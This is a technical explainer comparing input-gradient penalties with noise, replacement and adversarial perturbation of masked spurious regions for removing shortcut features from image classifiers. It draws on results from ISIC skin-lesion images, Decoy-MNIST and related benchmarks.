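# When penalizing input gradients on a spurious region differs from randomizing that region

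## Three ways to stop a model from using part of its input

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases where people will use the model. Ordinary training does not separate shortcuts from features that bear on the task, since both lower the training error, and the shortcut is often easier to learn. When someone knows which part of the input holds the shortcut, they can train the model not to depend on that part. Some methods penalize the gradient of the model's output with respect to that part. Others add noise to it or replace its content, while keeping the label the same. For very small noise, adding noise has nearly the same effect as penalizing the gradient. It is an open question how closely the two approaches agree when the changes are as large as those that occur when the model is used.

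A well-known case comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose collection of skin-lesion photographs is a common training set for diagnostic models. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 of these images, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images show a colourful patch, such as a sticking plaster, near the lesion, but none of the malignant images do. A network trained on them in the ordinary way learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. That rule never fails on the training data, but it would misclassify a malignant lesion with a plaster beside it.

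### Mask, gradient and curvature

A mask m marks the shortcut during training. It is an array of the same shape as the input x, with 1 at every irrelevant coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The masked coordinates form the region S, and the rest form the core C. If s and c are the values in S and C, the input is x = (c, s) and the model is a function f(c, s). The mask can differ between images, as it must when the shortcut is a patch whose position varies. If the shortcut is easy to recognize, an algorithm can produce the mask. For ISIC, Rieger and colleagues used a standard algorithm to cut each image into segments of similar colour, then masked the segments whose average colour was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone.

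The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input values, at one input. Its part on the region is ∇ₛf(c, s). A large entry marks a coordinate where a small change would move the output. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and it measures curvature, that is, how fast the gradient itself changes from place to place. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, put the two together in a second-order Taylor expansion along the region. For a change δ in the region's values,

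f(c, s + δ) ≈ f(c, s) + ∇ₛf(c, s)·δ + ½ δᵀHₛₛδ,

where Hₛₛ is the block of the Hessian that belongs to the region. If δ doubles, the gradient term doubles and the curvature term quadruples.

Two facts about neural networks complicate this picture. First, the gradient depends on whether the output f is a logit, a probability or the logarithm of a probability. A classifier usually ends in logits, one unbounded score per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that sum to 1. Second, many networks are ReLU networks, built from the function max(0, z), and their logits are piecewise linear in the input. The gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero inside each piece, and the gradient jumps at the kinks where pieces meet.

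### Three operations

The gradient penalty goes back, in the form that uses a mask, to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For training examples (cᵢ, sᵢ) with labels yᵢ and a loss ℓ, the quantity to minimize is

Σᵢ ℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ ‖∇ₛf(cᵢ, sᵢ)‖².

Ross and colleagues differentiated the sum of the log probabilities over all classes, which worked best in their trials, and added an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. They advised choosing λ so that the two sums have similar magnitudes, which meant λ = 1,000 in most of their experiments. The gradient penalty constrains the slope at one point for each training example, and its formula uses no value of the region other than sᵢ.

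Region noise leaves the gradient out and changes the data. The objective becomes

Σᵢ E ℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ + ε), yᵢ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

where E is the average over draws of the noise. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, proposed this objective for photographs, with noise on every pixel outside the core. The average runs over a space with thousands of dimensions and is hard to compute, so they tried two practical substitutes, random noise during training and a gradient penalty on the same pixels, and got their best results from both together. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, kept the ordinary loss and added to it a weighted average over several noisy copies of each example, with σ anywhere from 0.03 to 2. Either way, region noise constrains the average loss in a neighbourhood of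 each training example, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

Region replacement discards sᵢ altogether:

Σᵢ E ℓ(f(cᵢ, s′), yᵢ), with s′ drawn from a distribution q.

The replacement s′ has to be drawn from q independently of both the label y and the core c. Then s′ carries no information about y, so the best prediction from (c, s′) is the same as the best prediction from c alone, and a model that minimizes expected cross-entropy ignores the region wherever q puts any probability. The constraint therefore covers the region's whole range if q covers that range. If q only produces a black rectangle, training doesn't constrain how the model responds to a green one.

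The independence condition is easy to break. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) added "counterexamples" to the training set, which are copies of an image with the same label but a different irrelevant part. The irrelevant part could be randomized, set to an alternative value, or taken from another training example of the same class. The same-class swap is not independent of the label, and if the shortcut matches the class perfectly, the swap restores it. The paper's comparison used clothing images with a decoy patch in one corner, and its counterexamples randomized the decoy. Test accuracy was 48% without any correction, 82% with one counterexample per image and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also reached 85% on this small decoy.

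Ross and colleagues preferred a gradient penalty because perturbing the region requires a rule for what counts as a sensible perturbation, and that rule differs from one domain to the next. They also objected to deleting the region, because masks may be imprecise and a soft penalty does less harm when the mask is wrong. The need for a rule is a stronger objection to replacement than to noise, since adding Gaussian noise to pixels is easier than filling in a patch of skin convincingly.

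### The property to aim for

A model that does not use the region satisfies

f(c, s) = f(c, s′) for every core c and all values s and s′ that the region can take.

This is a property of the whole function, and it is sometimes too strict a requirement. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick whose flame is so bright that it hides the stick. The flame is not part of the object, but it is good evidence that a match is there, so a model that ignored it would do worse. There is no similar justification for letting a model use a plaster beside a skin lesion.

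A gradient penalty driven all the way to zero delivers something weaker, namely ∇ₛf(cᵢ, sᵢ) = 0 at each training example. The gap is visible in the identity

f(c, s′) − f(c, s) = ∫₀¹ ∇ₛf(c, s + t(s′ − s))·(s′ − s) dt,

which holds for any smooth f (and for ReLU networks too, with the usual care at kinks). The difference between two region values adds up the slope along the whole path between them, and the penalty controls the slope only where a training example happens to sit. A function can be level at those places and climb in between, as a small network that Heo and colleagues trained on two-dimensional data in fact did.

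Noise and replacement also fall short of the property because they act on the loss. Suppose the logit for the correct class in a two-class problem exceeds the other by 9 with a patch and by 5 without it. The output depends on the patch, but the loss is close to zero in both cases because the correct class has over 99% probability. This dependence is usually harmless, but it matters when the core is ambiguous and a shift of a few units in the logits decides the answer.

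### A running example

The smallest example of all this has one core feature c and one region value s. In training, s is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, so the model f(c, s) = s fits the training set perfectly. If a fair coin flip determines s at deployment, the model is right half of the time.

Here the gradient penalty applies to ∂f/∂s only at s = 0 and s = 1. Region noise with σ = 0.1 keeps s close to its original value of 0 or 1. The midpoint is five standard deviations from either, so the noisy s still almost always reveals the label. Region replacement with a fair coin makes s disagree with the label in half of the draws, so the model f(c, s) = s is wrong on half of its training data. A same-class swap would always leave s unchanged.

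ISIC is a milder case than this. A patch always means the image is benign, but half of the benign images have no patch, so a network has to learn something about lesions to do well on images without one.

### The test beds

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Decoy-MNIST has two versions, which differ in an important way. In the original by Ross and colleagues, each image has a 4-by-4 grey square in a random corner, covering 16 of the 784 pixels. In training, the square's shade for digit y is 255 − 25y, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9; in the test set, the shade is random. Their network scored 96% on ordinary MNIST test images and 55% on the decoy test set.

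Heo and colleagues found that version too easy to reveal differences between methods. In their version, the decoy fills the half of the image next to the digit, and the two halves swap positions at random. In training images, every pixel of the decoy half indicates the label. In validation and test images, the decoy corresponds to a different, random label. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, not much above the 10% expected from random guessing.

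The Plant data come from Schramowski and colleagues, who imaged discs of sugar-beet leaf lying on agar, a nutrient medium. Of 2,410 samples, 504 were healthy controls and 1,906 came from plants the team had infected with a leaf-spot fungus. A network reached 99% accuracy on the hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, but heat maps showed that it recognized infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently in the two groups. The team had not introduced this difference deliberately. The mask covers everything except leaf tissue. Since no test set without the confound existed, the team painted over the background of the test images. The uncorrected network scored 81% when the paint was the average colour of the background and 50% when it was the average colour of the full images, so the choice of replacement can change how accurate a model appears.

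Salient-ImageNet attempts this at scale. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the original Salient-ImageNet covers 232 of its classes with 52,521 images. For each class, it uses the five internal features of a trained network that best predicted the class. Five paid workers judged whether each feature showed the object itself (core) or something separate from it (spurious). The map of where the feature is active in an image serves as the mask. Singla and colleagues extended the scheme to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images. In their validation, workers agreed that a feature picked out the same thing across many images for 96% of core features and 87% of spurious ones, so the masks for spurious features are less reliable. Heo and colleagues used a subset of six classes and about 600 images.

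ColorMNIST, from Rieger and colleagues, gives each digit class its own colour in training and inverts the colours in the test set. Ordinary training gives 0.2% test accuracy, far below chance. The colour and the digit occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them, and the input splits into c and s only conceptually. ColorMNIST is therefore a borderline case of the problem, and failure on it is weak evidence about methods that assume a spurious region.

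Average accuracy can hide a shortcut, so Heo and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group of test examples the model handles worst. In ISIC, the groups combine the label with the presence or absence of a patch. There are only three because no malignant image has a patch. Ordinary training gave 96.5% accuracy on benign images with a patch, 79.6% on malignant images and 55.9% on benign images without a patch. The average of the three is 77.3%, while the worst-group accuracy is 55.9%. In Plant and Decoy-MNIST, the groups are the classes, and the altered test images expose the shortcut instead.

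The usual measure for Salient-ImageNet is relative core sensitivity, which compares a model's accuracy under noise outside the core with its accuracy under noise outside the spurious region. A higher score means more reliance on the core. Because the score is computed by adding noise, it may overstate how much models trained with noise rely on the core.

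## The case that a gradient penalty can stand in for noise

Training with region noise uses random draws to estimate an average. When the noise is small, that average has a formula whose main component is a gradient penalty. In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) proposed minimizing this formula instead of adding noise. (Tikhonov regularization adds a penalty on a function's derivatives to its training error.) If this works, the penalty is more convenient because it requires no random draws and no choice of noise distribution. Bishop added noise to every input of the network, but the derivation is the same when noise is added only to the region.

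### The small-noise expansion

Take a model with one output f, a numerical label y and the error ½(f − y)². Let ε be Gaussian noise on the region, with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, independent from one coordinate to the next. Write r = f(c, s) − y for the residual, the amount by which the model misses the label. By Taylor expansion,

f(c, s + ε) − y = r + ∇ₛf·ε + ½ εᵀHₛₛε + …

and the square of this is

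r² + 2r ∇ₛf·ε + (∇ₛf·ε)² + r εᵀHₛₛε + …

The next step is to average over the noise. The term 2r ∇ₛf·ε averages to zero because ε does. The term (∇ₛf·ε)² averages to σ²‖∇ₛf‖², since the coordinates are independent and the cross products cancel. For the same reason εᵀHₛₛε averages to σ² tr Hₛₛ, where the trace tr Hₛₛ is the sum of the second derivatives along the region's coordinates. Third-order terms vanish because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the next terms are of order σ⁴. Dividing by two gives

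½ E[(f(c, s + ε) − y)²] = ½(f − y)² + (σ²/2)[‖∇ₛf‖² + (f − y) tr Hₛₛ] + O(σ⁴).

The first term in the square brackets is the gradient penalty, with λ = σ²/2. The second is a curvature term multiplied by the residual. Bishop's printed version has a factor of ½ on the curvature term, where the expansion gives 1. This error does not affect the conclusion, because the next step discards that term.

It makes sense to drop the curvature term because second derivatives take a lot of computation and the term can be negative. Wherever f is above y, a model could lower the value of the truncated formula without limit by making f curve sharply downwards. The truncation causes this problem, since the true noisy error can never fall below zero, but it still makes the full second-order formula unusable as a training objective.

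### Why the curvature term drops out

Suppose the data contain many labels for the same input x, and let m(x) be their average. The Hessian does not depend on the label, so averaging the curvature term over the labels turns (f − y) tr Hₛₛ into (f − m) tr Hₛₛ. Without noise, the function that minimizes the squared error is f = m. Small noise moves the minimizer to f = m + O(σ²). The curvature term multiplies f − m by another factor of σ², so at this minimizer it is of order σ⁴, and only the gradient term is left at order σ².

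Bishop stresses that individual residuals can be large, as long as their average is near zero. If 70% of lesions with a certain appearance are benign, coded as 1, the best output is 0.7. The error is −0.3 on each benign case and 0.7 on each malignant one, which averages to zero across these lesions.

The noisy error and the penalized error can have slightly different minimizers, although Bishop concluded that they share the same one. Both minimizers equal m plus a correction of order σ², but the corrections can differ because the curvature term is negligible at the minimum while its slope there is not. With a single region coordinate and evenly spread data, noise gives m + (σ²/2)m″ and the penalty with λ = σ²/2 gives m + σ²m″, so the penalty smooths m in the same places but twice as strongly. In practice people tune λ, so the factor of two is a weak objection to replacing noise with the penalty.

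The same calculation also implies that noise and the penalty both have little effect where the derivation is most accurate and the two agree closely. In a data set with a shortcut, m depends on the region because the region predicts the label. If training moves the model away from m only by order σ², most of that dependence remains.

### What the derivation assumes

A gradient penalty approximates noise only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. Otherwise, terms of order σ⁴ and above matter. The noise can be much larger when the model is nearly linear along the region than when it has sharp bends.

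Bishop also worked in the limit of a large data set. The argument about averaging the residuals requires many labels at or very near each input, but a collection of photographs has one label per image. The model must also be flexible enough to reach m. If it is too simple, its residuals keep the same sign across whole regions of the input space, and the curvature term does not average out there. Modern networks can often fit nearly every training label, which brings each residual close to zero and makes the curvature term small at each training example without any averaging.

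The last assumption concerns where the penalty applies. The derivation leads to an integral over the density p(x) of the data,

½ ∫ ‖∇ₛf(x)‖² p(x) dx,

and practice replaces it with an average over the n training examples,

(1/2n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₛf(xᵢ)‖².

Bishop replaces the integral over the data density with a sum over training examples by writing the density as a set of spikes, one at each example. The sum is a good estimate of the integral if the examples lie densely enough. Images have thousands of coordinates, so neighbouring examples are far apart, and the sum doesn't directly limit the gradient between them. The assumption that the sum approximates the integral is therefore the hardest one in the derivation to defend for image data.

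### Linear models, where the link is exact

For a linear model none of these assumptions is necessary. Let f = w_C·c + w_S·s + b, with separate weights for the core and the region. Under noise the residual becomes r + w_S·ε, and

½ E[(r + w_S·ε)²] = ½r² + (σ²/2)‖w_S‖².

For a linear model with squared loss, the second-order expansion is exact because the model's gradient on the region is w_S everywhere and its Hessian is zero. With λ = σ²/2, noise and the penalty therefore give the same objective for every choice of weights, for any σ and any data set size. The noise need not be Gaussian, provided it has mean zero and the same variances. This is ridge regression with the penalty applied only to the region's weights.

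The running example shows what the two methods do when they agree perfectly. The region value s equals the label, 0 or 1, and the two labels are equally common. Now let the core feature c be a blurred copy of the label, with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The best linear model that ignores s gives c a weight of 0.5. Minimizing the objective above on unlimited data gives these weights, whichever of the two methods one uses:

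| σ | λ = σ²/2 | Weight on c | Weight on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

At σ = 0.1 both methods leave the shortcut almost intact, and at σ = 3 both nearly remove it. The two methods can therefore agree exactly and both be too weak. The strength required also grows with the number of pixels that carry the shortcut. But for a linear model, the penalty works as well as noise, since every noise level has a matching λ.

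The exactness depends on both the squared error and the linear model. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is not quadratic in the logits, so it leaves higher-order terms even when the logits are linear in the input.

### The same result for classifiers

Bishop extended the argument to cross-entropy. For a model that outputs a probability p between 0 and 1, the penalty that remains at small noise is

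(σ²/2) ‖∇ₛp‖² / (p(1 − p)).

This is again the squared gradient, but weighted according to the model's confidence, so the link between the gradient penalty and noise holds exactly as stated for only one choice of output to differentiate.

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) presents a more general version. Its method, SITAR, adds noise to a latent vector z instead of to the image's pixels. An encoder network turns the image into this short list of numbers, and training encourages each number to capture a separate property, such as colour or stroke shape. SITAR adds noise to each coordinate in proportion to how strongly that coordinate correlates with the label, on the assumption that shortcuts correlate more strongly than core features do. The classifier's loss combines the cross-entropy on the noisy input with a consistency term, the squared difference between the logits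 with and without noise.

Their Theorem 1 expands this loss for small noise. Let V be the covariance matrix of the noise, J the matrix of first derivatives of the logits, and H_k the Hessian of the logit for class k. Let g and H_ℓ be the gradient and Hessian of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. If the logits and the loss are three times continuously differentiable, the average loss equals

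ℓ(f(z), y) + tr[(½H_ℓ + I) J V Jᵀ] + ½ tr[V Σₖ gₖHₖ]

plus terms of third order in the size of the noise. The proof takes the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss, drops the linear term because the noise has mean zero, and uses the chain rule to split the Hessian of the loss into a part with first derivatives of the logits and a part with second derivatives.

The theorem does not require V to have a special form, so it also covers region noise on pixels. Setting V to σ² on the masked coordinates and zero elsewhere reduces the formula to a gradient penalty and a curvature term on that region alone. The curvature term has the same structure as Bishop's. Its weight gₖ is the predicted probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. Like the residual in Bishop's term, this weight is small when the predictions are right. Pal and colleagues keep the curvature term but note that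 it vanishes if the classifier is locally affine (a linear function plus a constant), which leaves only the gradient penalty.

When the noise is small, a gradient penalty is a close substitute for a consistency loss, under much weaker assumptions than Bishop's argument needs. The consistency loss compares the model's output on the noisy input with its output on the clean input, so the residual is zero without noise. To second order, the average loss is therefore tr(J V Jᵀ), the squared gradient of the logits, with no curvature term. This holds for any smooth model and any number of examples, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

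In the SITAR experiments, the benefit of noise depended on where it was aimed. Pal and colleagues used a two-class version of ColorMNIST in which 25% of the labels are wrong by design, so a model relying on shape alone can reach about 75% accuracy. When colour matched the label in every training image, ordinary training scored 0% on test images with the colours reversed, and SITAR scored 70.3%. Noise of equal strength on every latent coordinate did not help. Unlike the pixels, the latent vector had a coordinate that represented mostly colour. These results support penalizing only the directions that carry the shortcut. They are less direct evidence that a penalty can replace noise, because Pal and colleagues trained with noise throughout and used the penalty to explain why the noise worked.

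### The practical case

Ross and colleagues arrived at the gradient penalty by treating the input gradient as an explanation of a prediction and trying to correct explanations that experts knew to be wrong. They did not start from noise, and they objected that perturbing the region requires a rule for how to change it. For a plaster in a photograph of skin, for example, the rule would have to specify whether to change the plaster's colour, shape or position, and by how much.

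The penalty also does not apply to gradients on the core. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients there but decided against it, because a good classifier often has small gradients far from its decision boundary and nobody knows beforehand how large they should be. An example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty. If the mask covers the whole input, the method reduces to Drucker and Le Cun's 1992 technique, which penalizes all input gradients to improve accuracy on new data.

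The main experiment used the original Decoy-MNIST and a network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Without a penalty, the network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test set. Penalizing the gradient on the grey squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same level as on ordinary MNIST.

Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, Ross and colleagues joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a gradient penalty on those four inputs, accuracy was almost the same with and without them, across 350 random splits of the data. The second experiment used tiny coloured images in which two rules held at once, one about the corner pixels and one about the top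 row. The network always learned the corner rule under ordinary training, but it learned the top-row rule when trained with a penalty on the corners. This took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the data set, but only 50 when every training batch included some of them.

The penalty only had to roughly match the loss in magnitude. An error of a factor of ten in λ made little difference, though a λ that was far too large reduced the network to guessing. This tolerance is useful because ordinary validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, so the user cannot use them to find which λ removes it.

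The penalty takes more computing time than ordinary training because training must differentiate through the input gradient. Heo and colleagues found that it made training on the ISIC skin images 2.3 times slower. Noise avoids the second differentiation, but a steady estimate of the average requires several passes per example.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) later repeated the Decoy-MNIST result. A network without any correction scored 78.9% on the test images, and the penalty of Ross and colleagues raised this to 98.8%, the same as training without decoys. On clothing images with decoys, the penalty raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% for training without decoys. On ISIC, accuracy changed much less, from 93.0% to 94.2% on test images with a patch and from 88.4% to 88.1% on those without one. Either the patch was doing little harm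 to that network in the first place, or the penalty did little to reduce the patch's influence, and we can't tell which from overall accuracy.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the decoys differ. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put a square in all four corners instead of one. These decoys lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%, and fine-tuning with feedback on just 189 training images brought it back to within 1.7 percentage points of the original.

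Heo and colleagues later remarked that all the methods they knew of did equally well on the original Decoy-MNIST, the version used by Rieger and colleagues. This is weak support for the view that a penalty can replace noise. When every method brings accuracy back to the level of clean data, each one has removed a small and simple decoy, but the methods may have done so in different ways and may not agree on a harder problem. Heo and colleagues gave the small number of decoy pixels as a key reason why that version was easy.

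Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail, also supports the substitution. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, applied the gradient penalty to the whole input and found that it protected networks about as well as adversarial training, or better. Adversarial training is a perturbation method because it trains the network on the altered inputs, so in this case a penalty successfully replaced perturbations. However, the perturbations were small by design, and the Taylor expansion is most reliable for small perturbations.

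### From training examples to new data

If the penalty directly shrinks the gradient only at the training examples, its usefulness depends on whether the gradient is also small at unseen inputs. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam et al., 2023) studies this question for constraints on a model's explanations in general, with gradients as the main example.

Their framework uses a function φ(h, x) that is zero when model h satisfies the constraint at input x and positive otherwise. For a shortcut region, φ could be 1 if the gradient on the region exceeds some tolerance and 0 if it does not. Suppose h satisfies the constraint at k inputs drawn at random from the data distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of φ over new inputs from the same distribution is at most

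2Rₖ(G) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k).

The second term is small for realistic samples: with δ = 0.05, it is about 0.05 for 1,000 inputs and 0.01 for 20,000. The first term is more difficult. G contains the functions φ(h, ·) for every model h that training could produce. Its Rademacher complexity, Rₖ(G), measures how closely some function in G can match a random pattern of plus and minus signs at k inputs.

A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so knowing it at one input is enough. For a very flexible network, the bound can be uninformative. If the network can satisfy or violate the constraint in any pattern across the k inputs, then Rₖ(G) is ½ and the bound is at least 1, which rules nothing out because φ cannot exceed 1. This creates a tension in the case for the penalty, because Bishop's argument needs a model flexible enough to match the average label, but the guarantee for new data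 is useful only if the model's flexibility is limited.

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated how much a gradient constraint helps a model learn from few labels. Their constraint keeps the model's gradient close to that of a reference model, and they measured the benefit as the reduction in Rademacher complexity of the allowed models. For linear models with inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, keeping the weights within a small angle τ of the reference weights multiplies the complexity by roughly τ. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units, they bounded the complexity by 3τmC/√n, where τ is the largest allowed difference between the gradients, n is the number of labelled examples, and C bounds the typical size of an input. The standard bound is 2BC/√n, where B limits the total size of the output weights, so the constraint gives a lower bound when τ is below 2B/(3m).

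The result for ReLU networks assumes that the gradient constraint holds almost everywhere and that every linear piece of the network has some probability of containing data. It therefore describes the benefit of controlling the gradient across the input space, but does not establish whether a penalty at the training examples achieves that control. Pukdee and colleagues left weaker versions of the constraint to future work.

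Masks raise a further difficulty, which they illustrated with the MNIST experiment of Ross and colleagues. A person marks the irrelevant pixels in the training images but not in new ones. If the masks followed no pattern, it would be unclear what the constraint meant for new images. The guarantee still holds if a reasonably simple function, such as a small network, could approximate the constraint, and simpler constraints need fewer masked examples. The constraint for a patch of bright colour beside a lesion is probably simple enough.

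All of these guarantees concern new data from the training distribution. In the running example, s still equals the label in such data, and in ISIC, patches still appear only beside benign lesions. The input that causes the trouble, a malignant lesion beside a patch, has probability zero under that distribution, so a guarantee about averages does not cover it. The guarantees about accuracy have the same limitation. By Pukdee and colleagues' measure, the benefit of a constraint shrinks to zero as the number of labelled examples grows, because enough labels would identify the best model for the training distribution. When the data contain a shortcut, that model may be the one that uses the patch, and more labels of the same kind will not change this.

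Their experiments directly tested the methods on new inputs. They generated data from a known function and gave each method the function's exact gradient at 20 points, along with 10 to 50 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. When the function was linear, adding a gradient penalty greatly reduced the error. When it was a network with one hidden layer, the model trained with the penalty did not reproduce the correct gradients at new inputs. A second method came closer. It repeatedly fitted a helper model that satisfied the constraint and stayed close to the main model on the unlabelled data, then trained the main model to imitate the helper. The penalty's failure shows that, even in a network with a single hidden layer, the right gradient at the training points need not carry over to the inputs between them. It does not show that the penalty would fail on Decoy-MNIST, where thousands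 of masked images constrain the gradient instead of 20 points.

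## The case for perturbing the region directly

A gradient penalty limits the slope at each training input, so it directly constrains the model's behaviour only near that input. Heo and colleagues concluded that training should change the region itself and keep the label the same. They treat a mask as defining the set of all inputs that share an image's core and differ only in the region. An ideal model would classify all of them alike.

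Perturbing the region treats the shortcut problem as one of robustness, so researchers can use existing defences against adversarial examples. These methods search for the worst change to an input or bound its effect. Most of the evidence for perturbation comes from them, because plain random noise did poorly in the same experiments.

### The objective and its three versions

Heo and colleagues add one term to the ordinary loss:

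Σᵢ [ ℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ), yᵢ) + α max ℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ.

The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ lets each coordinate of the region move independently by up to κ in either direction, so the allowed values form a box around sᵢ. The core stays fixed, and α sets the weight of the worst case relative to the original example. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so the paper tries three substitutes.

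Avg-Ex replaces the maximum with an average over K random draws:

(α/K) Σₖ ℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ + εₖ), yᵢ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Avg-Ex trains on the clean loss plus the loss under ordinary region noise. The small-noise expansion applies to it directly, which makes it the literal counterpart of the gradient penalty.

PGD-Ex searches for the worst change by projected gradient descent, a standard way of constructing adversarial examples. The search begins with a small or zero δ and repeats the step

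δ ← clip( δ + η sign(∇ₛℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ + δ), yᵢ)) ),

where η is a step size and "clip" moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. Each step raises or lowers every pixel of the region in whichever direction increases the loss. After seven steps, the training algorithm computes the loss at the final δ and updates the weights to reduce it.

PGD-Ex has its own small-perturbation link to a gradient penalty. For small κ, the maximum loss over the box is

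ℓ(f(cᵢ, sᵢ), yᵢ) + κ‖∇ₛℓ‖₁ + O(κ²),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The penalty that appears here is on the gradient of the loss, and it is not squared. With a larger κ the search recomputes the gradient at each new position, so it can respond to a slope that is absent at sᵢ and appears further away. It can also stop at a local maximum and miss a worse point elsewhere in the box.

IBP-Ex avoids the search by computing an upper bound on the worst loss with interval bound propagation. Every input coordinate starts as an interval with a centre and a radius. The radius is κ in the region and 0 in the core. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns centres μ and radii r into

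centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is an increasing function, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, every class has a lower and an upper bound on its logit. IBP-Ex then takes the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others, and trains on the cross-entropy of that combination. No change inside the box can produce a higher loss.

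The bound can be much too pessimistic because it treats the units in a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose two hidden units both equal s, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but the bound gives each unit the interval [0, 1] and therefore gives the output [−1, 1]. These errors build up from layer to layer.

The two combined methods add the gradient penalty, with its weight λ, to the objective of PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex.

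### Why noise reaches further in principle

There is an exact formula for the function that best fits a training set under noise. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, derived it for noise on the whole input. A network trained with squared error on noisy copies of n examples tends towards

g(x) = Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h) yᵢ / Σⱼ k((x − xⱼ)/h),

where k is the density of the noise and h its scale. Statisticians know this weighted average as the Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression estimator. The weight of each label yᵢ is proportional to the probability density with which its example produces the noisy input x.

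If the noise affects only the region, an example can produce the input (c, s) only when its core is exactly c. The sums then run over the examples with that core:

g(c, s) = Σ φ(s − sᵢ) yᵢ / Σ φ(s − sᵢ), over all i with cᵢ = c,

where φ is the Gaussian density with standard deviation σ. If every training core is distinct, each sum has a single term, the densities cancel, and

g(cᵢ, s) = yᵢ for every value of s.

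The best fit therefore does not depend on the region at any training core, whatever the value of σ. The same holds for cross-entropy, where the best predicted probabilities are the same weighted average of the labels. The gradient penalty constrains a flexible model far less, because it fixes only the slope at (cᵢ, sᵢ).

Photographs nearly always have distinct cores, but the result changes when cores repeat. Suppose two training examples share a core, one with s = 0 and label 0, the other with s = 1 and label 1. At s = 1 the formula gives

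g(c, 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/(2σ²))),

which is almost exactly 1 for σ = 0.1, 0.62 for σ = 1 and 0.51 for σ = 3. With small noise, the best fit still reads the label from the region. Bishop's analysis, with its many labels at or near each input, is closer to this case than to a finite image collection.

Training still gives a weaker guarantee than the exact result. A Gaussian has some density everywhere, but with σ = 0.1 a draw moves s from 0 to 1 or beyond only about once in 10²³ attempts. The trained network's behaviour at s = 1 therefore depends on how it extrapolates from the values near 0 seen in training. For the exact result to matter in practice, the noise has to be about as wide as the changes that will occur in use. The formula also does not constrain the network at cores absent from the training set. A network could learn to ignore the region at every training core by memorizing the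 labels and still rely on it in a new photograph.

### Theorem 2 and the coverage constant

Heo and colleagues tried to describe how far the protection extends, using a theorem about a simple model with one core feature and one region feature. They fit the function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. A length scale θ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs can differ much. They give 1/θ² a Gamma distribution with mean ρ rather than fixing θ. A small ρ means the functions are very smooth.

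An input counts as covered if the trained model's loss there is below a small threshold. The coverage constant C is the greatest distance, along the region, from any input to its nearest covered input. Despite its name, a smaller C means better coverage. Theorem 2 then gives the bound

|f(c, s + δ) − f(c, s)| ≤ 2Cρ δₘₐₓ fₘₐₓ,

where fₘₐₓ is the largest value of the function and δₘₐₓ is the largest distance along the region between an input and the closest training example.

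The smoothness of the Gaussian process limits the slope along the region to ρ δₘₐₓ fₘₐₓ. Every input lies within C of a point where the output is correct, so the output can differ from its correct value by at most C times that slope. The outputs for two arbitrary region values can therefore differ by at most twice that amount.

In the running example, take a core whose training example has s = 0. Ordinary training covers only that value, so s = 1 is a distance of 1 away. If worst-case training succeeds everywhere in its box, the distance falls to 0.4 with κ = 0.6 and to 0 with κ = 1. In that last case, the bound allows no dependence on the region, even for a function that is not smooth. Theorem 1, the corresponding result for the gradient penalty, has no quantity like C, so only stronger smoothing can help, and that usually weakens the response to the core as well.

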